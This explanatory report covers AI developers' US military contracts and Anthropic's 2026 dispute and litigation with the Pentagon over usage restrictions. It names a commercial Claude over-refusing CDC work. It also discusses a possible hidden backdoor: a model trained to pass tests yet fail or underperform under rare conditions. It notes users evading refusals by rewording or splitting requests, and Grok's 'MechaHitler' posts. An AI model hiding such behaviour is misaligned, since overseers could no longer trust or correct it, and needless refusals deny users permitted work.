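# AI developers' contracts with the US military and the dispute over usage restrictions

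## How do frontier AI models reach the US military?

Since 2024 the US military has used general-purpose AI models that private companies build mainly for civilian customers. The main suppliers are Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, known as frontier developers because they train the most capable models. A developer normally sells its model under a usage policy, contract terms that restrict what a customer may do with it. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that its AI suppliers permit "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's products endanger government systems. Meanwhile, Anthropic's rivals reached agreements with the Pentagon. Anthropic went to court. One court has since ruled for Anthropic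 and another for the Pentagon, each under a different statute.

### The suppliers and the customer

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also commits itself to a public purpose. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes its guiding principle as making the most capable AI systems also the safest. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, whose launch in November 2022 set off the current AI boom. Google makes Gemini, and xAI, which Elon Musk founded, makes Grok. The four companies compete, but Google owns at least a tenth of Anthropic's stock, as does Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, according to Anthropic's (2026) disclosure to a federal appeals court.

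The customer is the US Department of Defense, also called the Pentagon. Congress named it the Department of Defense in 1949, but it has called itself the Department of War since an executive order of September 2025, so both names appear in court papers. Pete Hegseth heads the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

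The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is the Pentagon's central buyer of AI. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* describes how it took on that role. After ChatGPT appeared, the Pentagon set up a group called Task Force Lima, which studied the technology for almost 18 months before endorsing further investment. The CDAO then worked with the Army to offer a set of commercial models to offices across the department. Hegseth has also ordered the department to buy more commercial technology of every sort, from software to drones. The Pentagon is thus buying existing products that, unlike a missile built to military order, come with their makers' acceptable-use policies.

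### What the models do for military staff

A large language model is a program that generates text in response to a user's written request, called a prompt. Its developer trains it on an enormous amount of writing, from which it learns detailed statistical patterns in language. The same model can summarize a report, draft a memo or write computer code without separate programming for each task.

An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a database, to carry out a task without a person directing each step. In an example from Breaking Defense, an ordinary model can plan a vacation itinerary and pick out good hotels, while an agent could also book the rooms on the traveler's credit card.

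Much of the military use is desk work. When Anthropic first offered Claude to defense agencies in November 2024, Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) listed uses that included reviewing and preparing documents and helping officials make time-sensitive decisions. The officials would keep their authority over those decisions. The military has also experimented with using agents for the reading, scheduling and drafting behind any plan, staff work that people previously did. According to Breaking Defense, the CDAO wants AI both in back-office processes similar to a corporation's and in functions unique to the military.

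Some uses are closer to combat. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. In an April 2026 order, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit) wrote that the Pentagon began using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations", but it did not name any. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* reproduces the order. Breaking Defense reported in 2025 that the military severely restricted, but did not forbid, projects that would let software use lethal force without human authorization.

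All of these uses are subject to the technology's weaknesses. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists as undisputed facts that language models can give answers that conflict with their trainers' goals, or repeat mistaken judgments from their training data. The risk is greater when a model works as an agent with little human supervision.

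### Direct contracts and prime contractors

A developer can sell to the Pentagon directly, as the four companies did under the CDAO's 2025 awards, each worth up to $200 million. The talks that later broke down also began over a proposed direct arrangement to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal platform for commercial AI models.

Alternatively, a developer can reach the military through a prime contractor, a company that holds its own government contract and builds other firms' products into what it delivers. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to military and intelligence agencies, filled this role for Anthropic. On November 7, 2024, the two companies announced a partnership with Amazon Web Services. The announcement, published in TechPowerUp's *Anthropic and Palantir Partner to Bring Claude AI Models to AWS* (2024), describes Claude running inside Palantir's AI Platform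 and processing "vast amounts of complex data". Axios reported that the system was rated Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's standard for cloud systems that hold information classified up to Secret. Anthropic trains the model, Amazon runs the computers, and Palantir supplies the software that analysts use.

Working through Palantir had a clear advantage for a young company, because classified networks are slow to enter and Palantir already had a product on them. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, and the cloud authorizations that Claude received in June 2025 covered only unclassified and "controlled unclassified" information. In March 2025 the Pentagon also began using Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic made for national security customers, again through partner platforms. A year later, Anthropic's complaint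 described Claude as "reportedly" the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems. This is one party's account, but it helps explain why the dispute over Anthropic's terms became so heated.

The prime-contractor route separates the developer from the military user, partly by contract. The companies that agreed to Anthropic's Pentagon usage policy were the platform partners, and Michael wrote in a memorandum of March 2, 2026, that the terms were in Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor". If a military unit broke those terms, Anthropic would presumably have to raise the matter first with its own business partner.

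According to the undisputed facts before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's part in deployment ends when it hands over a finished model. Cloud providers and the Pentagon then run their own security tests and evaluations, which Anthropic neither performs nor supervises. The deployed model does not change, so to improve it Anthropic has to train a new one that replaces it entirely. The company cannot see what military users ask. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic has no access to the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything.

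A direct contract would not let the developer see how the military uses its model, because the court described Anthropic's role in the same way whether it delivers to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor. An intermediary reduces the developer's view further because it also handles dealings with the customer, so the developer may learn of a use second-hand or not at all. One episode in the court record suggests how this can go wrong. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of the company's technology in a military operation when speaking to a software vendor that supported operations. The Pentagon counted this against Anthropic. Nobody disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon, before the designation, that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

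The Pentagon worried about depending on Anthropic. In his memorandum, Michael warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during a war, and that the military would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found in August 2026 that Anthropic had no way to access a model once it was deployed, and that the government had not rebutted Anthropic's evidence on this point and had backed away from the claim.

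This does not fully resolve the Pentagon's worry, because a developer has full control of a model until delivery and trains every replacement itself. In its April order, the D.C. Circuit noted that the Pentagon relies on Anthropic for regular updates to Claude, with built-in safeguards against uses that Anthropic considers harmful. The judges told both sides to address whether the company could affect its models before delivery as well as after.

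### How the developers came to accept military work

Several of these companies once chose to keep more distance from the military. Google had a contract on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that applied AI to drone video, and the work caused an outcry in 2018. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, recounts that Google did not renew the contract. Also in 2018, Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" and weapons whose main purpose is to injure people. But in the same statement, it promised to keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

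Google dropped the list on February 4, 2025, and added that date to the top of the old page. *Responsible AI*, Google's post announcing the new principles, cites a global competition for AI leadership and the belief that democracies should lead it. Fortune (2025) reported that a spokesperson pointed to this post when a journalist asked about the change, though the post does not mention the abandoned promises. Google still promises to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to weigh whether benefits substantially outweigh risks, but it now judges each project individually instead of refusing outright to build weapons.

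OpenAI had changed its usage policies a year earlier. Until January 10, 2024, they banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept (2024) noticed when the second phrase disappeared. In its changelog, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology*, OpenAI gave the same date and described the rewrite as an effort "to be clearer". A spokesperson gave Verdict a more concrete reason, which was that OpenAI was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and the old wording left it unclear whether such work counted as military. The revised policy still forbade users to "develop or use weapons" but no longer ruled out the Pentagon as a customer.

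Anthropic entered the military market through its partnership with Palantir, and to do so it relaxed its rules for Pentagon work, which had fewer restrictions than those for commercial customers. It is undisputed that these rules always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. xAI announced a government business unit along with its July 2025 award. By that summer, all four companies were selling to the Pentagon, but the terms were still unsettled.

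### Timeline, 2025 to 2026

The later entries refer to two statutes. Section 3252 is the Pentagon's own supply-chain law, and Anthropic challenged its use in the federal trial court in California. Section 4713 is part of a 2018 procurement law, and challenges under it go to the D.C. Circuit. The court dates come from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case histories, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* for California and *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* for Washington.

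- June and July 2025: The CDAO makes its awards, first to OpenAI and then to Anthropic, Google and xAI.
- Fall 2025: During talks about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon tells Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses".
- January 9, 2026: Hegseth orders an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.
- February 24 to 27, 2026: Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept. Amodei refuses. President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announces the designation.
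- March 3, 2026: Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk under both statutes.
- March 9, 2026: Anthropic sues in California and petitions the D.C. Circuit.
- March 26, 2026: Judge Lin temporarily blocks the section 3252 designation.
- April 8, 2026: The D.C. Circuit declines to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considers the case.
- August 27, 2026: Judge Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims and sets aside the section 3252 designation. The government's appeal from the March order was still open in October.
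- September 25, 2026: The D.C. Circuit upholds the section 4713 designation, a victory for the Pentagon and the president, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) put it. The vote is two to one.
- October 13, 2026: Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argues that the ruling exposes US firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that the court would probably grant it.

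## What did the Pentagon buy from the four developers in 2025?

On June 16, 2025, the Pentagon awarded OpenAI an agreement to build prototypes of "frontier AI capabilities". According to the Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025*, the prototypes were for "both warfighting and enterprise domains", where "enterprise" means the ordinary running of a large organization. Three more awards followed on July 14, in almost identical wording. According to CDAO (2025), they went to Anthropic, Google and xAI, and the Pentagon may spend up to $200 million under each of the four agreements.

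The Department of Defense's formal notice of the July awards, *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025*, lists Anthropic, Google's public-sector arm and a San Francisco company called AIQ Phase LLC, but does not mention xAI. xAI almost certainly signed through AIQ Phase, since that company's agreement has the same date, value and purpose as the other two, and the four agreement numbers run in sequence.

The CDAO wanted "agentic AI workflows", or chains of tasks for AI agents. A Pentagon official said in Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) that OpenAI's prototypes would go beyond the language models the Pentagon already had. The Army was already using language models to draft purchasing documents and to turn presidential orders on aid to Ukraine into entries in its equipment-tracking system. Doug Matty, then head of the CDAO, listed warfighting,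 intelligence, business and enterprise information systems as areas for the new tools. The Pentagon's announcement of OpenAI's award named no specific missions, as the trade site DefenseScoop pointed out the next day.

The companies gave somewhat more detail. OpenAI (2025) said it would help improve health care for service members and their families, the handling of program and purchasing data, and cyber defense. It called this work "administrative operations", a milder term than "warfighting". Anthropic planned to build prototypes by fine-tuning its models, or training them further, on Pentagon data, and to work with defense experts on how adversaries might use AI. Google offered its AI chips, its data centers and Agentspace, a product for running agents (Kelly, 2025, *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*). xAI promised engineers with security clearances and custom models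 for classified settings, according to *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025).

### Agreements outside the procurement rules

All four awards are "other transaction agreements", a type of contract exempt from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which sets standard terms for most government purchases. Congress first allowed them in 1989 for DARPA's research projects, and later extended them to the whole Pentagon and to prototypes and production. A prototype can be a new military application of a commercial product, which is roughly what the CDAO ordered.

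GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a study by Congress's audit office, explains that these agreements attract companies put off by government accounting rules and demands for intellectual property. The two sides start from a "blank sheet of paper" and negotiate terms that suit the project. The Pentagon can use such an agreement on grounds that include the participation of at least one "nontraditional" contractor, a category broad enough to cover Microsoft. In return, the government gives up some oversight of costs, and GAO also warned of reduced accountability and transparency.

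Such agreements were common by 2025. The Pentagon committed more than $18 billion through them in fiscal 2024, up from $1.8 billion in 2016. In March 2025 Hegseth made them the default for projects on the Pentagon's software acquisition pathway, and an executive order the next month directed the department to prefer them.

A successful prototype can lead to a much larger purchase. If the original award was competitive, the Pentagon may give the same company the production work without holding another competition. The Army did this with Microsoft's augmented-reality headset, signing a ten-year production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion. The program later ran into technical problems and was scaled back. A prototype agreement therefore also gave an AI developer an advantage in getting later production work.

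### $800 million on paper

The $800 million reported in headlines is the sum of four $200 million ceilings. According to its notices, the Pentagon "obligated", or legally committed, $1,999,998 to each company when it made the awards. That is a total of $7,999,992, about one percent of the headline figure.

The rest depended on later decisions by the Pentagon. Breaking Defense reported that spending would reach $800 million only if the CDAO exercised all its options. An option lets the buyer order more work on agreed terms but does not require it to. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* instead described the four companies competing for task orders, each covering one defined piece of work under the wider agreement. The Pentagon's notices for the AI awards mention neither options nor task orders, so it is unclear which account is right. Under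 either account, a developer could count on only the first $2 million.

HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, an entry in a commercial database of federal contracts, tracks OpenAI's agreement. As of March 31, 2026, more than nine months after the award, it still showed $2.0 million committed and none of the next $198 million. The agreement's potential value had risen by one dollar, to $1,999,999, and its end date had moved from June 2026 to June 2027.

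HigherGov's entries for Anthropic (*HQ08832590014*), Google (*HQ08832590013*) and AIQ Phase (*HQ08832590015*) also show $2.0 million each, but they were last updated in August 2025, so later spending may be missing. All three agreements run from July 15, 2025 to July 14, 2027. That fits the two-year term Anthropic announced, although the Pentagon had estimated in its notices that the work would be complete in July 2026.

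These figures may understate what the developers eventually earn from the prototypes. GAO found that the Pentagon does not systematically track standard production contracts that follow prototype agreements, so an outsider would struggle to trace the money. Other parts of the military also bought from the developers separately. HigherGov's *HB00012690001* records a one-year agreement of October 2025 in which U.S. Cyber Command committed $3.5 million to OpenAI for "AI platform training", more than the CDAO had committed to the company under its better-known award.

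The full ceiling would have been only 2 percent of the $10 billion in annual revenue that OpenAI claimed in June 2025, and the amount actually committed was 0.02 percent. The awards were probably worth more to the developers as a way into the Pentagon than as income, and neither side had much money at stake in them when they later disputed the terms.

### The objections to xAI's award

About a week before xAI announced its award, the company updated its chatbot, Grok, which then began posting racist comments and calling itself "MechaHitler", Mathews reported. xAI had apologized only days before announcing the award, according to AFP's *Pentagon inks contracts for Musk's xAI, competitors* (2025). Musk had also just spent months in government running a campaign to cut federal contracts.

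Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Hegseth about the award in September. *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk’s “Grok”* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025) sets out her objections. Grok had produced Holocaust denial and other falsehoods, and it seemed to lack the usual safety filters. Musk had access to sensitive contracting and personnel data while he was in government, and Warren saw no sign that the contract limited his ability to collect and use data about national security or his competitors. She asked whether officials had discussed the contract with Musk while he worked for the government, what xAI was supposed to do, and who would be accountable if Grok failed.

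Warren also cited a former Pentagon contracting official who said the xAI award "came out of nowhere" when other companies had been under consideration for months. HigherGov lists the AIQ Phase agreement as openly competed, like the other three. This is only weak evidence against the official's account, because the listing doesn't give the number of bidders or explain how the Pentagon chose, and a late entrant could still have won an open competition.

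A Pentagon representative had already told Mathews in July that it was "excited to work" with xAI and the other companies and wanted more experience with frontier AI. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government and had just added xAI to its catalogue, said it welcomed all American companies and models that "abide by our terms and conditions". Neither reply, as Mathews quoted it, addressed Grok's posts. Perhaps the best argument for the Pentagon is that it was buying prototypes from four competing suppliers, had committed very little money to each, and could drop one that performed badly.

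In the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, the researcher Heidy Khlaaf made a broader criticism that applied to all four companies. Khlaaf argued that military and safety-critical systems have always required an independent assessment of the supplier's claims. Some experimental projects can do without such testing, but Khlaaf thought the four companies' projects could not, since the Pentagon itself had said they would address critical national security challenges.

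### One-dollar software and GenAI.mil

The developers were also seeking business from civilian agencies, at prices far below the Pentagon awards. On August 6, 2025, GSA (2025) announced that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency. Six days later, GSA announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches of government, also for $1. Google had agreed in April to a temporary 71 percent discount on Workspace, its suite of office software. Any federal agency could buy Grok through xAI's listing in the GSA catalogue.

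At such prices, the companies clearly wanted regular users more than revenue. OpenAI renewed its offer in September 2026 on different terms, waiving a license fee that it put at $15 per user per month and halving its usage charges (*Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, 2026). At that list price, a year of licenses for 10,000 employees would cost $1.8 million, close to what the Pentagon had committed to OpenAI's whole prototype agreement.

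The Pentagon began its own mass rollout on December 9, 2025, with the launch of GenAI.mil. Google's Gemini for Government was the first model on it, and the War Department (2025) said others would follow. Staff could use it for sensitive but unclassified information. DefenseScoop's *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools* (2025) reports that Emil Michael promised to put AI on the desktops of 3 million employees, troops and contractors within the week, for organizational, intelligence and warfighting work.

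The launch was abrupt. DefenseScoop reported that staff saw a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI", and that people in one senior Army official's office wondered whether hackers had sent it (cited in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*).

Grok and ChatGPT did not join Gemini on GenAI.mil until August 31, 2026, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Gemini had been the only one of the four companies' models on the platform for almost nine months. Lopez, in the Pentagon news article *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, suggested that staff could now get a second and third opinion. The War Department had announced an agreement on December 22, 2025, to add Grok in early 2026, along with live information from X, Musk's social network. In January 2026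 Hegseth said that Grok would be available "later this month", as quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. OpenAI published *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) on February 9.

Claude was still not on GenAI.mil because talks about adding it had collapsed over Anthropic's usage terms. By then the platform had 1.7 million users, a little over half of the Pentagon's workforce. In September 2026 the Pentagon's top AI officer said it had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Much of this use is probably routine. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told Quiroz-Gutierrez that most military work is unclassified and heavy on documents, in fields such as personnel, logistics and contracting. The developers reached separate agreements for classified networks in 2026.

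### What the public knew about usage terms

The Pentagon's 2025 contract notices and the CDAO's July announcement contain no restrictions on how the military could use the models. The little that the public learned about any restrictions came mostly from the developers.

OpenAI was the most specific about usage limits. It wrote that every use under the agreement had to be consistent with its usage policies, and one of its officials told Breaking Defense that these prohibited using its technology to develop or use weapons. Anthropic advertised its "strict usage policies" as a reason to trust Claude with sensitive work, but its announcement did not list them or mention either of the two restrictions it later defended in court. Kelly promised "responsible" AI on Google's behalf and mentioned no limits. The xAI statements quoted in Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon*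 were about speed, efficiency and scientific problems.

OpenAI's statement did not say whether its limit was written into the agreement or only into its general usage policies, or what would happen if the Pentagon disagreed with its reading of "weapons". OpenAI can change its policies whenever it likes, as it did in January 2024 when it removed its ban on military uses, whereas a limit in the agreement would normally hold until both sides agreed to change it.

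The legal form of the agreements let the parties write the terms from scratch, so a developer could ask for restrictions that a standard contract would not contain, and the Pentagon could refuse them. Any follow-on production agreement would let both sides bargain again, with far more money involved.

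## How can a developer limit what a military customer does with its model?

Anthropic limits what people do with Claude by setting contract terms, training the model to behave in certain ways, and using software to monitor for harmful requests. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described these three layers of protection in its August 2026 order. All three apply in full to the commercial version of Claude, but each is less restrictive in Claude Gov, the version for national security customers.

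The court treated this description as undisputed, but nearly all of it comes from sworn declarations by two Anthropic executives. The government could have submitted evidence to rebut the declarations but did not. It even relied on one of the executives, Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, for an account of how the Pentagon tests models. In the parallel case before the D.C. Circuit, the Pentagon did contest Anthropic's account of what the company can do after it delivers a model.

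### Training

A language model's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training. Anthropic uses part of this training, known as alignment, to make Claude follow human values and intentions more reliably. Claude also learns to refuse some requests during this part.

A refusal trained into a model works on any network, even without a connection to Anthropic. However, training can only make a refusal more likely. Anthropic explained in its complaint that a model picks its response from a range of probable ones instead of following fixed rules, so it may answer the same prompt differently each time. A determined user can also reword a request or break it into parts that each look harmless.

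Anthropic alone controls how a model is trained, up to the point of delivery, but customers can ask for changes. The company built Claude Gov using feedback from national security agencies, which needed better handling of classified information, stronger skills in certain languages and better analysis of cybersecurity data. Commercial Claude may refuse to work on classified documents at all. Anthropic says Claude Gov is less likely to refuse that work or requests about military operations or threat analysis. Some of the training for the military therefore loosened the limits on the model.

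In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which lacked that special training and refused some of the agency's prompts. The court did not describe the prompts, but the CDC presumably asks about dangerous pathogens, and a developer has good reason to limit what a public model says about them. Judge Lin attributed the refusals to the choice of model. That suggests the model's training caused them, though the commercial version's monitoring may also have contributed.

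Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to make the model suitable for the CDC, and told the Pentagon by email that the issue was "now almost resolved". Government lawyers later repeatedly cited the incident as one reason the Pentagon had lost trust in the company. Lin found nothing in the record to suggest that the CDC thought the limits malicious or careless, or disliked Anthropic's solution. The Pentagon still had some reason for concern, because the CDC apparently discovered the limits only when they interfered with its work, and it needed the developer's help to remove them. A military unit in the middle of an operation might not have time to wait for that help.

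### Monitoring

A developer can monitor requests as they come in. The commercial version of Claude has real-time safeguards that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes intervene. For this kind of monitoring, developers often use classifiers, which are separate programs that estimate how likely a prompt or an answer is to be harmful. They also use probes, which check the model's internal calculations for warning signs.

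These tools can catch requests that training misses. A developer that operates them can also tighten them soon after it discovers a new kind of misuse, without retraining the model. But on classified networks, the government and its contractors run the computers, so they decide whether the monitor is on, what it blocks and who reads the results.

Claude Gov's monitor only records risk scores, and only the Pentagon and its contractors could read them. The scores could help them find misuse by their own staff, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and so cannot use them to check on its customer. In February 2026, OpenAI reportedly agreed with the Pentagon on a "safety layer" for its own models.

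### The usage policy for the Pentagon

A usage policy can forbid uses that no software would detect. Anthropic's customers agree not to put Claude to certain uses for which, in the company's view, it "has not been developed or is not ready". According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit, the company has never supplied a model to anyone without such a policy.

Anthropic's policy for ordinary customers would rule out much of what a military does, because it forbids them to exploit weaknesses in computer systems, design weapons or watch people without their consent. Anthropic therefore wrote an addendum for the government, and by January 2026 its Pentagon policy allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence work. Anthropic said in its complaint that the government may use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence only if it collected that intelligence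 lawfully. In February 2026, Amodei wrote in a public statement for Anthropic that national security agencies were using Claude for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations.

The restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans stayed in place throughout, but both are narrower than they may sound. Anthropic's complaint describes a ban on lethal autonomous warfare "without human oversight", which would apparently let the military use Claude to help plan a strike that a person then approves. The surveillance restriction covers only mass surveillance of Americans, so it doesn't rule out spying on foreigners or, probably, investigating one particular American. Neither restriction has an obvious boundary, because people can disagree about how much oversight is enough or how many targets make surveillance "mass".

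According to the undisputed facts, the policy is "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic cannot enforce by technical means. That can only be true of models already in use, since Anthropic could in principle train a future model to refuse the prohibited requests.

### Why Anthropic kept the two restrictions

Anthropic's main objection to using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare was that the model is not reliable enough. The company alleged in its complaint that it had neither trained nor tested Claude for this use, and that Claude could not do such work responsibly without human oversight, "at least at present". Language models sometimes produce confident but false statements. Someone reading a model's summary of a report can catch such an error, but nobody has that chance when a weapon chooses and attacks targets on its own. Anthropic warned in its brief that a mistake could contribute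 to the deaths of US service members or civilians.

Anthropic gave technical and legal reasons for its limits on surveillance. It told the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. It also argued that AI increases both the chance of mistakes and the damage they do. Its legal reason was that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". Agencies once needed people to read the material they collected, which limited how many Americans they could watch closely, but a model can read it far faster.

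In an email of January 15, 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from its knowledge of how its models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes". He denied that the company was second-guessing the Pentagon's operational expertise. His argument is fairly convincing for autonomous weapons, because a manufacturer usually knows best what its product can and cannot do. It is less convincing for surveillance, where much of the dispute is about gaps in the law. A more reliable model would not close those gaps, and many people would say that Congress should decide how to close them.

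Anthropic also said that giving up the restrictions would contradict its "deeply held values", so the Pentagon had reason to see the restrictions as partly a policy position. Anthropic's evidence on reliability also had a gap, because a company that has never tested its model for a use cannot say how often the model would fail at it. The Pentagon could have answered that it would run its own tests.

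### What Anthropic can do after delivery

The model Anthropic delivers has fixed weights. It does not learn from prompts, and new data cannot change its weights without further training. Emil Michael warned in his memorandum of "drift", in which Claude would degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. The undisputed facts in the California case rule this out for a deployed model. A fixed model can go out of date, but that does not give its developer any control over it.

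Anthropic said in its brief that it has "no back door or remote kill switch". It also cannot quickly fix a dangerous flaw in a model, because any fix means training a complete replacement.

Before anyone uses the replacement model in operations, the Pentagon and the cloud providers test it with prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behavior with set baselines and human responses. Anthropic's role is to respond to the Pentagon's requests and feedback. If the Pentagon is not satisfied, it can withhold approval and keep its current version.

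In a declaration filed in the D.C. Circuit, Michael disputed part of this account, claiming that Anthropic could still affect how its models work after delivery. The disagreement seems to have been partly about Anthropic engineers with security clearances. Anthropic answered that these engineers could reach a deployed model only if the Pentagon gave them access, and would then work on the Pentagon's behalf and under its oversight. An engineer with access could still do harm before anyone noticed, as any trusted insider could. But the Pentagon can reduce that risk by deciding whom to admit and watching what they do, and the risk doesn't amount to remote control by the company.

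### One request, step by step

An example shows how the layers work together. Suppose an analyst at a military agency uses Claude Gov through a contractor's platform on a classified network. The agency has location records from millions of American phones. The analyst asks Claude to match the records to names and home addresses, and to list everyone who attended a series of political rallies. Under Anthropic's policy, this would almost certainly be mass surveillance of Americans.

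1. Before the analyst logs on, Anthropic has finished its training and delivered the model, and the contractor has accepted the usage policy. Any tendency to refuse such requests is already in the weights. The Pentagon has had a chance to find it in testing, and Anthropic can make no further technical changes to this version.

2. The analyst types the request. The usage policy forbids it, but the policy cannot stop the text from reaching the model. The contractor could have built a check into its own platform, or the agency could have a rule against such requests. Anthropic does not know that anyone has asked.

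3. The monitor gives the prompt a risk score. Even if the score is very high, the prompt still goes through. An official with access to the scores might follow up later, but Anthropic cannot.

4. Claude responds. This is the only point at which one of Anthropic's layers could stop the analyst, and it would work only if training led the model to refuse. The analyst could then try again in different words, or ask Claude to match two lists without saying where they came from.

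5. If Claude does the work, someone has broken the usage policy. Anthropic would find out only through a leak, an audit or a report from the contractor. It could then complain to the contractor, pursue whatever remedies its contract gives it, or decline to supply the next version. It could not switch off the model in use.

If the phones belonged to foreign arms smugglers instead, the analyst might use almost the same words and Claude would do almost the same work, but Anthropic's policy would allow it. The prompt may not reveal whose phones they are. Similarly, a model that identifies a vehicle in a photograph may have no way to tell whether a person will check its answer or an autonomous weapon will act on it directly. Training and monitoring are poorly suited to restrictions that depend on facts outside the prompt. A contract can refer to those facts, but only people who know them can say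 whether the customer has complied.

### The Pentagon's concern about the next version

Of Anthropic's three layers, only training can still stop a request on a classified network, and the Pentagon does not control the training. This led to the Pentagon's most serious technical objection, that Anthropic could train the next version of Claude to behave differently without telling anyone.

Michael repeated his warning about wartime interference in a declaration of March 17, 2026, in the California case, but in a second declaration a week later he discussed only the risk from updates. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". They described the threat as "model poisoning" and said Anthropic might secretly alter a model in advance to reflect "its moral and policy judgments".

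This objection reflects a real difficulty, because nobody can yet read a large model's weights the way a programmer reads source code. Government lawyers told Judge Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Testers have to judge a model by its responses, and they can try only a small fraction of the situations in which it will be used.

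A developer could in principle train a model to pass the tests and then fail under a rare condition the testers did not think of. Slightly worse performance on certain military tasks might be even harder to detect, because models make mistakes and vary their answers anyway. The Pentagon therefore has to trust its suppliers to some extent. TechSpot reported that James Harlow, a government lawyer, argued in court that the Pentagon needs them to be "forthright and honest".

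There is much less evidence that Anthropic would do this. Judge Lin noted that the government offered no evidence that the Pentagon's tests would miss a hidden change. The Pentagon was auditing the Anthropic software it already had for malicious or unintended intrusions, and the government did not claim that the audit had found any. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Google, OpenAI and xAI could hide unwanted behavior in a new version just as easily.

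An "any lawful use" clause would not remove the danger either. Anthropic argued in its brief that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms and then secretly subverted its systems. This is a good point about the clause, but it doesn't prove that a company that objects openly will never act covertly. The judges differed on how much the technology's opacity mattered. Judge Neomi Rao of the D.C. Circuit called Claude "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

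How the Pentagon can respond to a model trained to refuse certain uses depends largely on whether the developer discloses the training. If Anthropic trained the next Claude Gov to refuse mass surveillance of Americans and told the Pentagon, testers could examine the change and the Pentagon could reject the model. If Anthropic didn't disclose it, the Pentagon might learn of the change only when Claude refused a prompt, much as the CDC did. The Pentagon can protect itself by staying with a version it has already tested, but frontier models improve so quickly that it would soon be using a much less capable model than the newest ones.

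## Why did the Pentagon demand "any lawful use"?

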